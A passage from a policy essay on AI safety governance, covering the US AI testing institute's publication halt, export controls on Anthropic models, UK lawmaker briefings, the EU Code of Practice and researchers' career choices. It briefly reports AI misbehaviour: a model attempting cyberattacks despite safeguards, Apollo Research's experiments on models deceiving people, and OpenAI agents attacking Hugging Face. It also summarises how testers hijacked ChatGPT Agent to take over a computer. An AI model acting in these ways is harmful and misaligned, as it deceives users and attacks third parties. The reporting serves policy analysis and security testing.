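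The order does not forbid publication, and it provides for sharing assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The halt was therefore a separate decision. The administration could have made it without the order and could reverse it without amending the order.

The halt was also incomplete. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and published its findings. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests.

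CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models also reportedly no longer covered propaganda and censorship, the subject that the AI Action Plan had assigned to CAISI. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, raised this in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August (Khanna, 2026). He asked Lutnick to justify the omission, the blocked reports and the missing web pages by 1 September.

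In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the institute as having stopped publishing its research and mentioned no exceptions. The halt may have become stricter after July, or the reporter may have been thinking only of American models.

### The arguments for secrecy and for publication

The officials who ordered the halt were reportedly worried that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A public evaluation can help such people choose a model, and a detailed one may reveal how to get past the model's safeguards. The results of tests that draw on classified knowledge could also show an adversary what American agencies know.

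Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June. He supported the NSA's new role and asked the administration to let CAISI publish its findings "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and strengthen the field of AI testing. He said they also help businesses, because CAISI warned companies away from unsafe Chinese products by publishing its work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

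This request allows for withholding dangerous details, which is roughly what UK AISI does. In April it published how often Mythos Preview completed simulated attacks, but no instructions for repeating them. Mythos's general hacking skill was therefore public two months before the American halt. In July UK AISI did the same for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The security argument is strongest for methods and classified findings, and much weaker for general statements of what a model can do. It also fits poorly with what CAISI kept publishing. Attackers can try to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so announcing that it is good at hacking probably helps them more than announcing the same about a model its developer can monitor and switch off. Yet the assessments CAISI published in July were of a Chinese open-weight model and another model whose developer was about to release its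 weights.

Competition with China explains this choice better than fear of misuse does. The choice also gives the public a lopsided picture, because the US government reports on the dangers of Chinese models but not on those of American ones. Even if every published result is accurate, foreign governments have reason to doubt that the results were chosen fairly.

Secrecy also makes it harder to hold officials to account. Rost uses a definition in which a body is accountable when outsiders can see what it does, require it to justify itself and impose consequences. Members of Congress can question Lutnick about the halt because they know about it, but they can't easily question him about officials ignoring a warning in a secret evaluation.

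### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, three days after the Journal's report, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, Mythos and Fable. The day before, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent he was concerned that people could get around the models' safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that the controls led Anthropic to take both models offline entirely.

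Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order and had released the models knowing that someone might bypass their safeguards. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable. Whichever account is right, the order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before a release, so officials had to use export law instead.

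CAISI had little influence on the decision. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. But Transformer found that the outcome depended on a struggle between people with access to the president, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and former AI adviser David Sacks. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

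These alliances could shift quickly. Wiles had not usually dealt with AI policy, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), but she responded to Bessent's concern about what Mythos could do to the financial system. Sacks had already left his White House post, and Cairncross had clashed with Bessent. A CAISI researcher who wanted to affect the decision would have needed to know which of these people had influence that week and have a way to reach them.

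Transformer contrasts this with Britain, where UK AISI also has no regulatory powers but appears to have more influence across government. It notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is suggestive, but CAISI may have reported problems that the companies did not publish.

The episode could also discourage companies from cooperating with government tests. Anthropic said it had obtained approval and still lost the use of its products. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance with the voluntary framework. Anthropic, however, kept talking to the government. Commerce officials arranged to meet three of its senior technical staff the following Monday, and further meetings were planned with the CIA and Kratsios.

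### Fall's resignation and the move towards the White House

Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in office for three weeks, also became acting director of CAISI. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment "was always intended to be temporary" and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks (Axios' *Scoop*). The department's April announcement had simply called Fall the institute's next director. CAISI still had no permanent director by 8 November.

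Neither the department nor Fall has publicly given a reason for the resignation. Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, but it also says that Fall resigned. The evidence of White House pressure is much stronger for Burns.

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Clayton is one of four officials leading a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no legal authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

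On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute, by then called CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made, citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute about six months earlier (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)).

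The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former officials told the AP that the institute's link to the White House was informal and that the institute's officials had only recently been asked to report there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute, so it is unclear whether the three officials have moved or what they may decide without approval.

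Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, said the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy. Cairncross, one of the two men the officials would report to, had reportedly already helped to stop the institute's publications in June.

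Others think closeness to Trump could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it needs. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, and its evaluations had barely affected the decision on Mythos and Fable. An official who works beside the president's advisers has a better chance of explaining a test result before they act on it.

British experience gives this view some support. Jade Leung is both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute still publishes unwelcome findings about models from companies the government wants to attract. An institute can evidently work closely with a head of government without being silenced, but UK AISI also has a much larger budget and stable technical leadership.

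The American record so far favours the critics. If The Information's dates are right, Kratsios and Cairncross were already helping to manage the institute when officials stopped its publications and its tests of Anthropic's models had so little influence. After two months of closer White House involvement, the institute had less freedom and no visible gain in influence. The new arrangement might work better, since the officials would be closer to the decisions. Signs of improvement would be a larger budget request, a permanent director with technical standing or a decision that officials publicly based on the institute's tests.

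### The effect on researchers

Researchers who have trained or tested frontier models at AI companies are useful to a government institute because they know where dangerous abilities tend to appear and can tell whether a poor result comes from a weak model or a badly run test. Burns's experience at two leading companies presumably helped him get the job and, if the Post's account is right, was also the reason he lost it.

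The usual remedies for a conflict of interest, such as staying out of certain decisions, would not have helped him. According to the Post's account, the objection was to Anthropic in particular, at a time when the administration was fighting with the company.

Suspicion of Anthropic's connections was also spreading for other reasons. In the same month, the Washington Examiner reported on Biden-era officials with indirect links to the company. Someone persuaded by that report might see keeping a former Anthropic researcher out of the institute as a sensible precaution. But applicants can't know in advance which past employer will become a political problem, and OpenAI or Google could be next, under this administration or another.

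There is no general ban on hiring people from AI companies. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on OpenAI's language models, was still head of AI safety at CAISI in July 2026, according to Transformer. His post is less visible than the director's, and his former employer was not in a public fight with the Pentagon. A junior researcher from Anthropic who applied for a technical job might have no trouble, but nobody has publicly tested this.

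It is not known whether Burns's removal has deterred applicants. No evidence has come to light of a drop in applications, or of candidates turning down offers because of it. The search for a director may have taken a long time because good candidates refused the job, or because officials couldn't agree on what they wanted while they were reorganising the institute. The Associated Press mentions departures from the institute's staff but doesn't give the reasons.

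Many people still want to influence AI policy. The Federation of American Scientists reports in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) that more than 3,700 people applied for a policy fellowship at the organization. However, a fellow at a nonprofit can develop proposals for the government without depending on the White House for the job, so the number of applicants doesn't show how many people would accept a post at CAISSI.

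The risk of dismissal will probably still deter some candidates, particularly senior people at Anthropic, who would have to give up a large salary and might then lose the new job within a week and find the old one filled. Transformer suggests that a secure legal basis might help the institute attract more talent. A law could protect the institute's existence and duties, but unless it also limited the grounds for dismissal, a future director could be removed as Burns was.

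## How researchers advise legislators and help write rules

AI safety researchers can influence a government without working for it. Some brief legislators and their staff, often through campaign groups that put research into plain language. Others help officials write rules or assess the science behind them. In Britain, briefings have won public support from more than 100 lawmakers since late 2024, but no law has followed. In the EU, outside experts drafted a code of practice that most leading American AI developers have signed.

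### What lawmakers and their staff know

A British MP usually has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes how this limits what lawmakers know about AI. García Martínez works for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI that would far exceed human abilities). Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, she briefed more than 70 members of the UK Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By her estimate, 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. Their staff knew slightly more, though one staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" The staff also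 had little time to learn.

Staff in the US Congress were in a similar position in 2023. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, discusses 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held that May and June while working for the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit. Staff wanted to know what a large language model was and how many companies built the most advanced ones. Many said they had been desperate to catch up on AI but had a hundred other priorities.

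Some of these gaps lasted. García Martínez quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who met with at least five congressional offices in December 2024 and found them surprised that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. In the summer of 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, briefed British parliamentarians at Evidence Week, an event run by the charity Sense about Science. Wymes recalls in *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (2026) that some visitors knew the AI industry in detail while others were meeting the basic concepts for the first time.

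Companies also explain AI to lawmakers. Mass_Driver counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. Several British MPs and staffers told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that hearing about the risks was refreshing.

### From first contact to a public commitment

ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for members with a known interest in AI, which was slow, and then started writing to the rest. Cold emails worked better than she expected. When she got no answer she wrote again, often several times, because she thought people replied if her email was at the top of their inbox at the right moment. Nobody complained, and a few people thanked her. In Washington, Orpheus sent one short email to staff who covered technology policy, and was impressed by how many replied.

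Before meeting a British parliamentarian, ControlAI's staff read what the member had said about AI in Parliament. Two of them usually attended the meeting, which lasted about 45 minutes. They began with a sentence signed in 2023 by many AI scientists and company heads: "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They then showed the list of signatories, explained how developers train AI models and why nobody fully understands the resulting models, and asked the member to support a campaign statement.

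The campaign statement repeats the 2023 sentence, adds that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI asks for public support because private reactions are hard to read. García Martínez points out that politicians and their staff are polite and rarely tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time. Orpheus noticed the same thing about congressional staff and looked for other signs of interest, such as introductions to colleagues or a request to comment on a draft.

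Once members have signed, ControlAI asks them for introductions and helps them raise the subject themselves. Some supporters have written articles, including LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), which proposed the UK AI Security Institute as the regulator of the most powerful systems. Other groups do similar work. PauseAI, for example, campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. An MP who opened a debate on AI in December 2025 thanked two of its members for helping with the preparation, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records.

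Arguments from the briefings have also appeared in debates. When the House of Lords debated superintelligence in January 2026, one peer cited a recent remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that he would advocate a pause in AI development if other companies and countries joined in (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Warnings from company heads are central to ControlAI's pitch, and the peer named ControlAI as part of a growing coalition, but the peer could easily have read about Hassabis's remark in a newspaper.

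The American meetings were less uniform. Orpheus mostly met legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. They discussed extinction risk, deepfakes and how to regulate AI without losing to China. There was no statement to sign, so the meetings produced only contacts. About one office in ten was thinking of introducing AI legislation or joining someone else's. Orpheus counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill along, and thought that finding them was probably most of the trip's value.

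### What persuaded lawmakers and what failed

García Martínez found that a claim about extinction was much more convincing with famous names attached. If she just said that AI could wipe out humanity, she had to prove it herself, but the 2023 list showed members that Nobel laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said so too. Some replied that company heads exaggerate AI's power to attract investors. She answered that independent scientists give the same warning, and that some employees have given up valuable shares to speak out.

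Polls and press cuttings helped because members want to know whether voters care. Comparisons with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to demonstrate safety before the public uses them, also helped. She used Apollo Research's 2024 experiments on scheming as evidence that models can deceive people, usually with an article in The Times about the experiments. This is one of the clearer examples of technical safety research reaching legislators, and it required both a campaigner and newspaper coverage.

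Both accounts suggest that advisers had been too timid. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version of ControlAI's statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 people did. Orpheus expected congressional staff to dismiss the idea as science fiction, found that most didn't, and regretted having said so little about loss of control. People who agree to a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the idea than their colleagues, so we can't infer from either experience how a typical legislator would react.

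Agreement often did not lead to action. Many congressional staffers seemed worried about extinction and were glad that someone else was working on it. A British parliamentarian interrupted one of the briefings to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" ControlAI now brings up possible next steps earlier. In Washington, staff kept asking Orpheus for draft legislation, but it had none.

Long documents were another mistake. Orpheus had helped write a response of more than 20 pages to a government consultation and later wished it had been much shorter. Halfway through the trip, Orpheus began handing out a single printed page. The Oxford team spent months refining a script of under five minutes on how Britain could secure access to frontier AI, but hardly used it because visitors asked about their own concerns, from national security to skills. Bringing several researchers with different specialities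 was more useful. Wymes considers the contacts made that day perhaps the most valuable outcome, but names no decision that they affected.

### How much the signatures prove

In her first account, García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she met had backed the statement. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by February 2026 she had held 140 introductory briefings, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone, and the campaign had more than 100 supporters. By 5 May 2026, it had 125 supporters and the group had held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting.

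These May figures come from an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and they disclose this conflict of interest. ControlAI supplied much of their data and commented on a draft.

The rise from one in three to almost one in two may mean that the briefings improved. García Martínez also describes a change in who attended. After the first 40 or 50 supporters, existing supporters began introducing colleagues, and members found it easier to sign once people they trusted had done so. Some of these later recruits might have signed without a briefing, and many evidently did, since a rate of 48.5% over 160 meetings accounts for about 78 of the 125 signatures. The other 47 or so must have come by email or some other route.

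New signatures slowed, although she wrote in February that the message was spreading "faster and faster". ControlAI gained its first 100 supporters in about 13 months, or nearly eight a month, and then about five a month until May. In late July, Fortune (2026) still put the number at more than 125. The group may have shifted its effort to other work, such as the bill described below.

The campaign has no comparison group of similar members who weren't briefed, so the assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. It concludes that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate, but this depends on who is counted. ControlAI's total includes 32 members of devolved legislatures, and the 93 members at Westminster are split almost equally between MPs and peers. The table below counts only MPs, using the assessment's figures for the three other campaigns that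 have a clear total and sought support for a specific demand mainly from sitting MPs.

| Campaign | MPs in support | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, for binding AI regulation | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

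By this measure, ControlAI was about as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. It was also promoting a far less familiar cause. Parliament had already passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour began, but almost no legislator anywhere had signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI began. Matching Zero Hour's pace with about three people working on Parliament is a respectable result, though not the exceptional one the assessment describes.

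### From support to legislation

Some of ControlAI's supporters have proposed legislation. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. Sobel drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input. It would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, for instance if AI threatened to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale. In a later PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel urged the House of Lords to take up this "kill-switch", so the Commons had evidently not adopted it.

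On 8 September he introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI had written it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, as its *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains. The bill would also restrict the precursors of superintelligence, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, bills from individual members very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

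The bill lacked government support from the start. Three days after its introduction, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back it and to seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November. The letter had fewer signatures than ControlAI has supporters at Westminster, which suggests that some who favour regulation in general don't want a ban, or at least not this one.

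The government's position on AI legislation had changed little during the campaign. In February 2026 Lord Leong told the House of Lords that ministers would legislate "where necessary" but carefully, to avoid stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026)). In July a minister answered a question about AI legislation by pointing to a planned bill on regulation for growth (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The government gave campaigners a small opening in September, when it said it was exploring narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)).

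In the autumn the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that it lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) cites a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is much weaker than a ban. Narayan's argument also doesn't cover systems that companies build abroad.

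ControlAI has concentrated on ordinary members of Parliament, while AI companies have concentrated on ministers, who control most of what Parliament passes. In official records from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and AI companies or their allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry representatives outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, though, and the records leave out meetings with special advisers. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office and, according to the group's *Campaign Statement*, presented it with an earlier draft bill. Still, ControlAI's 125 supporters have little control over the parliamentary timetable and could have less effect than a handful of ministers.

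Parliament's interest has also grown for reasons other than the campaign. García Martínez herself cites sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. Breese adds attacks by AI agents on government websites and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly. Parliament also has other sources of advice. In September its Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called for a broad AI law and a single regulator after an inquiry into AI and human rights (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026)).

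ControlAI has begun similar work in Canada and the United States. In about nine months, one employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers, and a team equivalent to 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of the US Congress and staff in more than 90 offices. The Canadian meetings contributed to several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence.

### Writing the EU's Code of Practice

Outside experts have more direct influence when officials ask them to write the rules. The EU's AI Act sets only broad duties for companies that make general-purpose models. Those with the most capable models, for example, must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks that could affect the EU as a whole. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it must find another way to show the EU AI Office that they are obeying the law.

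The office began with a public consultation in summer 2024 that drew about 430 responses. It then appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics and policy researchers, to lead four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the best-known scientists to warn about AI, chaired the group on technical ways of reducing risk. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on each draft. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

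One of the Code's main requirements began as a proposal by safety researchers. In 2023 METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, promoted "responsible scaling policies", in which a company states in advance which dangerous abilities would oblige it to add safeguards or stop. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and sixteen companies promised similar frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Six months later, the Code's first draft included a requirement for developers of the most capable models to have a "Safety and Security Framework". This became the first commitment in the final version's safety chapter. A company that signs has to define levels of risk, say which it will accept, and explain what it will do as a model approaches them.

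The largest developers already had such frameworks when the chairs started work. This must have made the requirement easier to retain, since developers who objected to it would have been objecting to their own policies. The history is good evidence that researchers' ideas can become part of a legal regime, but weaker evidence that experts can impose requirements that companies dislike.

The list of risks that companies had to address changed more between drafts. The first draft included large-scale discrimination, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of further risks for companies to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that this made protections for fundamental rights optional. The final Code names four risks that companies must always assess: loss of control,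 cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over these. On this point, researchers concerned with catastrophic risk got most of what they wanted, while those concerned with discrimination did not.

The requirement for outside evaluation remained, with exceptions. A company that signs must have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for evaluators and found none. A shortage of evaluators could therefore excuse a company from outside testing.

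The companies had better access to the chairs than most other participants. The AI Office invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups mostly relied on written comments and large online meetings. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that this privileged access had weakened the text. The AI Office had a practical reason for the workshops, since only developers knew some details of how they train and test models. Outsiders can compare the drafts, but they can't tell whether a change came from the workshops, written comments or the chairs themselves.

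Twenty-six companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Code gained more force a year later, when the AI Office received its enforcement powers.

### Scientific panels, reports and consultations

The EU also has a standing scientific panel of outside advisers. The members advise on how to evaluate models and which ones pose systemic risks, so they help decide how the AI Office applies rules that others wrote. The Commission chooses the members and decides what to do with their advice.

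The International AI Safety Report summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. It makes no policy recommendations, which helps governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same summary. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the report, Bengio chairs it, and a secretariat at UK AISI supports the work. The first full edition, published in January 2025, had 96 contributing experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. A second edition followed in February 2026.

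At least one minister has used the report. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited it at the Munich Security Conference, warning that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". García Martínez then quoted Kyle and the report in her briefings. A politician can safely repeat a finding that an international panel has endorsed. But Kyle's speech did not lead to the binding regulation that ControlAI's supporters were asking for, and he couldn't have learned from the report which law to pass.

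The main advantage of a public consultation is that anyone can respond, but this also limits the influence of each response. Orpheus worked on a response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an American agency that asked in 2023 how to hold AI developers accountable. The agency received more than 1,400 comments. The Center for AI Safety proposed licences for advanced AI, which Congress has never created. The response also helped Orpheus by giving congressional staff a reason to meet and ideas to react to.

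### Research on how policymakers use evidence

Most research on why policymakers use or ignore evidence comes from health policy. In 2014 Kathryn Oliver and colleagues published a systematic review of 145 studies on the subject. The obstacles reported most often were poor access to good, relevant research and research that arrived too late. Collaboration between researchers and policymakers helped most often, along with better relationships and skills.

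This closely matches the accounts from London and Washington. Staff had no time to find or read papers, short documents worked better than long ones, and Wymes and Orpheus both valued relationships most. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the studies in the review recorded what people believed had helped or hindered them, as García Martínez and Orpheus do, and few measured whether a policy changed.

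Oliver and the political scientist Paul Cairney later reviewed the advice that academics receive on influencing policy. They found that it was mostly sensible but seldom tested, and that some of it conflicted. Academics hear that they should both build close relationships with policymakers and stay independent of them. Following the advice doesn't guarantee influence, since policymakers also respond to values, party politics and events. García Martínez's advice on suits, coffee and remembering names is similar. It may well be right, but she can't separate its effect from everything else that happened in Parliament.

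Experiments provide better evidence, though on easier questions. In Brazil, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly selected mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their towns became 10 percentage points more likely to send them. A mayor can introduce reminder letters cheaply and without anyone's permission, and no industry lobbies against them. A backbench MP who becomes convinced that superintelligence is dangerous has no comparable power to act.

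Other experiments have tested messages from voters. Daniel Bergan, a political scientist, found that an email campaign in New Hampshire made state legislators about 20 percentage points more likely to vote for a ban on smoking in workplaces. He and Richard Cole later found that phone calls to Michigan legislators increased support for an anti-bullying bill by about 12 points. ControlAI also asks voters to write to their representatives, and its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails. The group credits these with only five to ten signatures. It doesn't know how members would have behaved without the emails, so its estimate isn't directly comparable with the experimental results.

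ControlAI could run such an experiment itself by randomly choosing which of two similar groups of members to brief first, then comparing what they said and how they voted. The differences would probably be small, and members talk to one another, which would make them even harder to detect. The experiment would still be more informative than a running total of supporters.

### When governments are not interested

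Political interest in AI safety fell sharply between the Bletchley summit in 2023 and the Paris summit in early 2025. Jess Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, suggests three responses in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*.

Researchers can try to raise interest by making better arguments to decision-makers or the public, as ControlAI does. This works only on people who would care more if they knew more. Orpheus's meetings suggest that some people already know and still won't act.

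They can also accept a government's current level of interest and look for policies that reduce AI risks while serving a goal the government already has. Whittlestone's examples include AI tools for developing vaccines, preparation for major cyberattacks, and public bodies that track what AI can do. A government that wants economic growth might fund such a body to spot useful technology early. She insists that the second benefit must be real, and García Martínez similarly advises against changing one's message to suit each party. Someone who presents a safety measure as a growth policy will lose the government's trust when the growth doesn't appear.

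In a later comment, Orpheus made a similar point about Washington. American officials judge proposals by American interests, including competition with China, so arguments about the good of humanity do little to persuade them. By then, officials had accepted that AI mattered for national security, but Orpheus thought they still lacked an explanation of why leading the AI race would not be enough to make the United States safe, and specific proposals such as draft legal text or a memo to a particular agency.

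Whittlestone's last suggestion is to prepare proposals that have no chance today and keep them ready for when interest rises, perhaps after an accident. Sobel's kill-switch amendment, which he proposed in March 2026, is an example, although he probably hoped for quicker success. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that summer, he could point to a finished text that dealt with such an emergency. A researcher who started drafting after the attack would have needed weeks, and ministers might have moved on by then.

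## Why researchers choose companies or governments

AI safety researchers turned to companies largely because a company can act on a finding within days and its staff often share the researchers' training, vocabulary and friends. Access to models, pay and career prospects also attract researchers to companies. Freedom to publish varies more between individual employers than between companies and governments. Researchers disagree about where their work does the most good.

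Most of the evidence comes from people who have publicly explained their own career decisions. Some were recruiting for the employer they had chosen, and people bound by confidentiality agreements probably write less. Hard data cover only a few points, such as pay.

### Speed from finding to use

Bilal Chughtai collected arguments about company work before he joined a company's safety team, and published them as *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*. He points out that an outsider's paper improves a model only if the model's developers read it, think it good enough to change what they are doing, and use it. If the researcher works for the company, a manager is responsible for persuading the developers, though Chughtai warns that this can fail. Getting research into use quickly matters most to researchers who expect very powerful AI within a few years,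 because slower results may come too late.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, gave a similar reason for moving from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. He wrote in *Career Update* (2025) that he could have the most effect in the near term by influencing the design of frontier models before their release. His alternatives were founding a nonprofit and taking a university post. He didn't mention government.

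People in government worry about speed too. Jade Leung of UK AISI loses sleep over how much faster AI advances than governments respond, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

All of this is testimony, and the little data there is shows that a government institute's findings can also reach a product quickly. In July 2025, the American institute, then called CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker, but the testers combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let someone take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build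 more secure AI* (2025).

From May to August that year, UK AISI also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI's testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and the testers then attacked them again.

OpenAI chose these examples, which concern flaws it wanted to fix. Making a reluctant company change takes far longer. METR promoted its idea of company safety policies in 2023, but the EU could not enforce rules based on that idea until August 2026. Working through governments is slow mainly when it depends on a new law or an unwilling company.

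### Familiarity

AI safety researchers often know people at AI companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers often have close friends and partners at the companies and sometimes share homes with others in the field. Alex Altair, who had recently hired for a small research team, said "it's just so much easier" with someone he already knew, since a stranger has to be vetted first.

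A field that prefers people it already knows will also find it easier to deal with a company engineer than with a civil servant, though Transformer's article compares AI safety with academic science and hardly mentions governments. The commentator who posts as Akash wrote in *Akash's Shortform* that too many safety-minded people would stay at companies, partly because company staff know much more about AI and the work is more fun. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, wrote in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that some officials in charge of AI for a government don't know what a jailbreak is (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

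Many researchers are also uncomfortable with politics. In *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance and outreach?*, users of LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers publish, discussed why they wrote so little about politics. One thought that the forum rewards people for bluntly saying what they believe, while politics requires tact. Others blamed a shortage of advanced training and a distaste for politics, which they thought people could overcome. A commenter on *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* suspected that many people choose research because it interests them, even if other work would reduce the danger from AI more.

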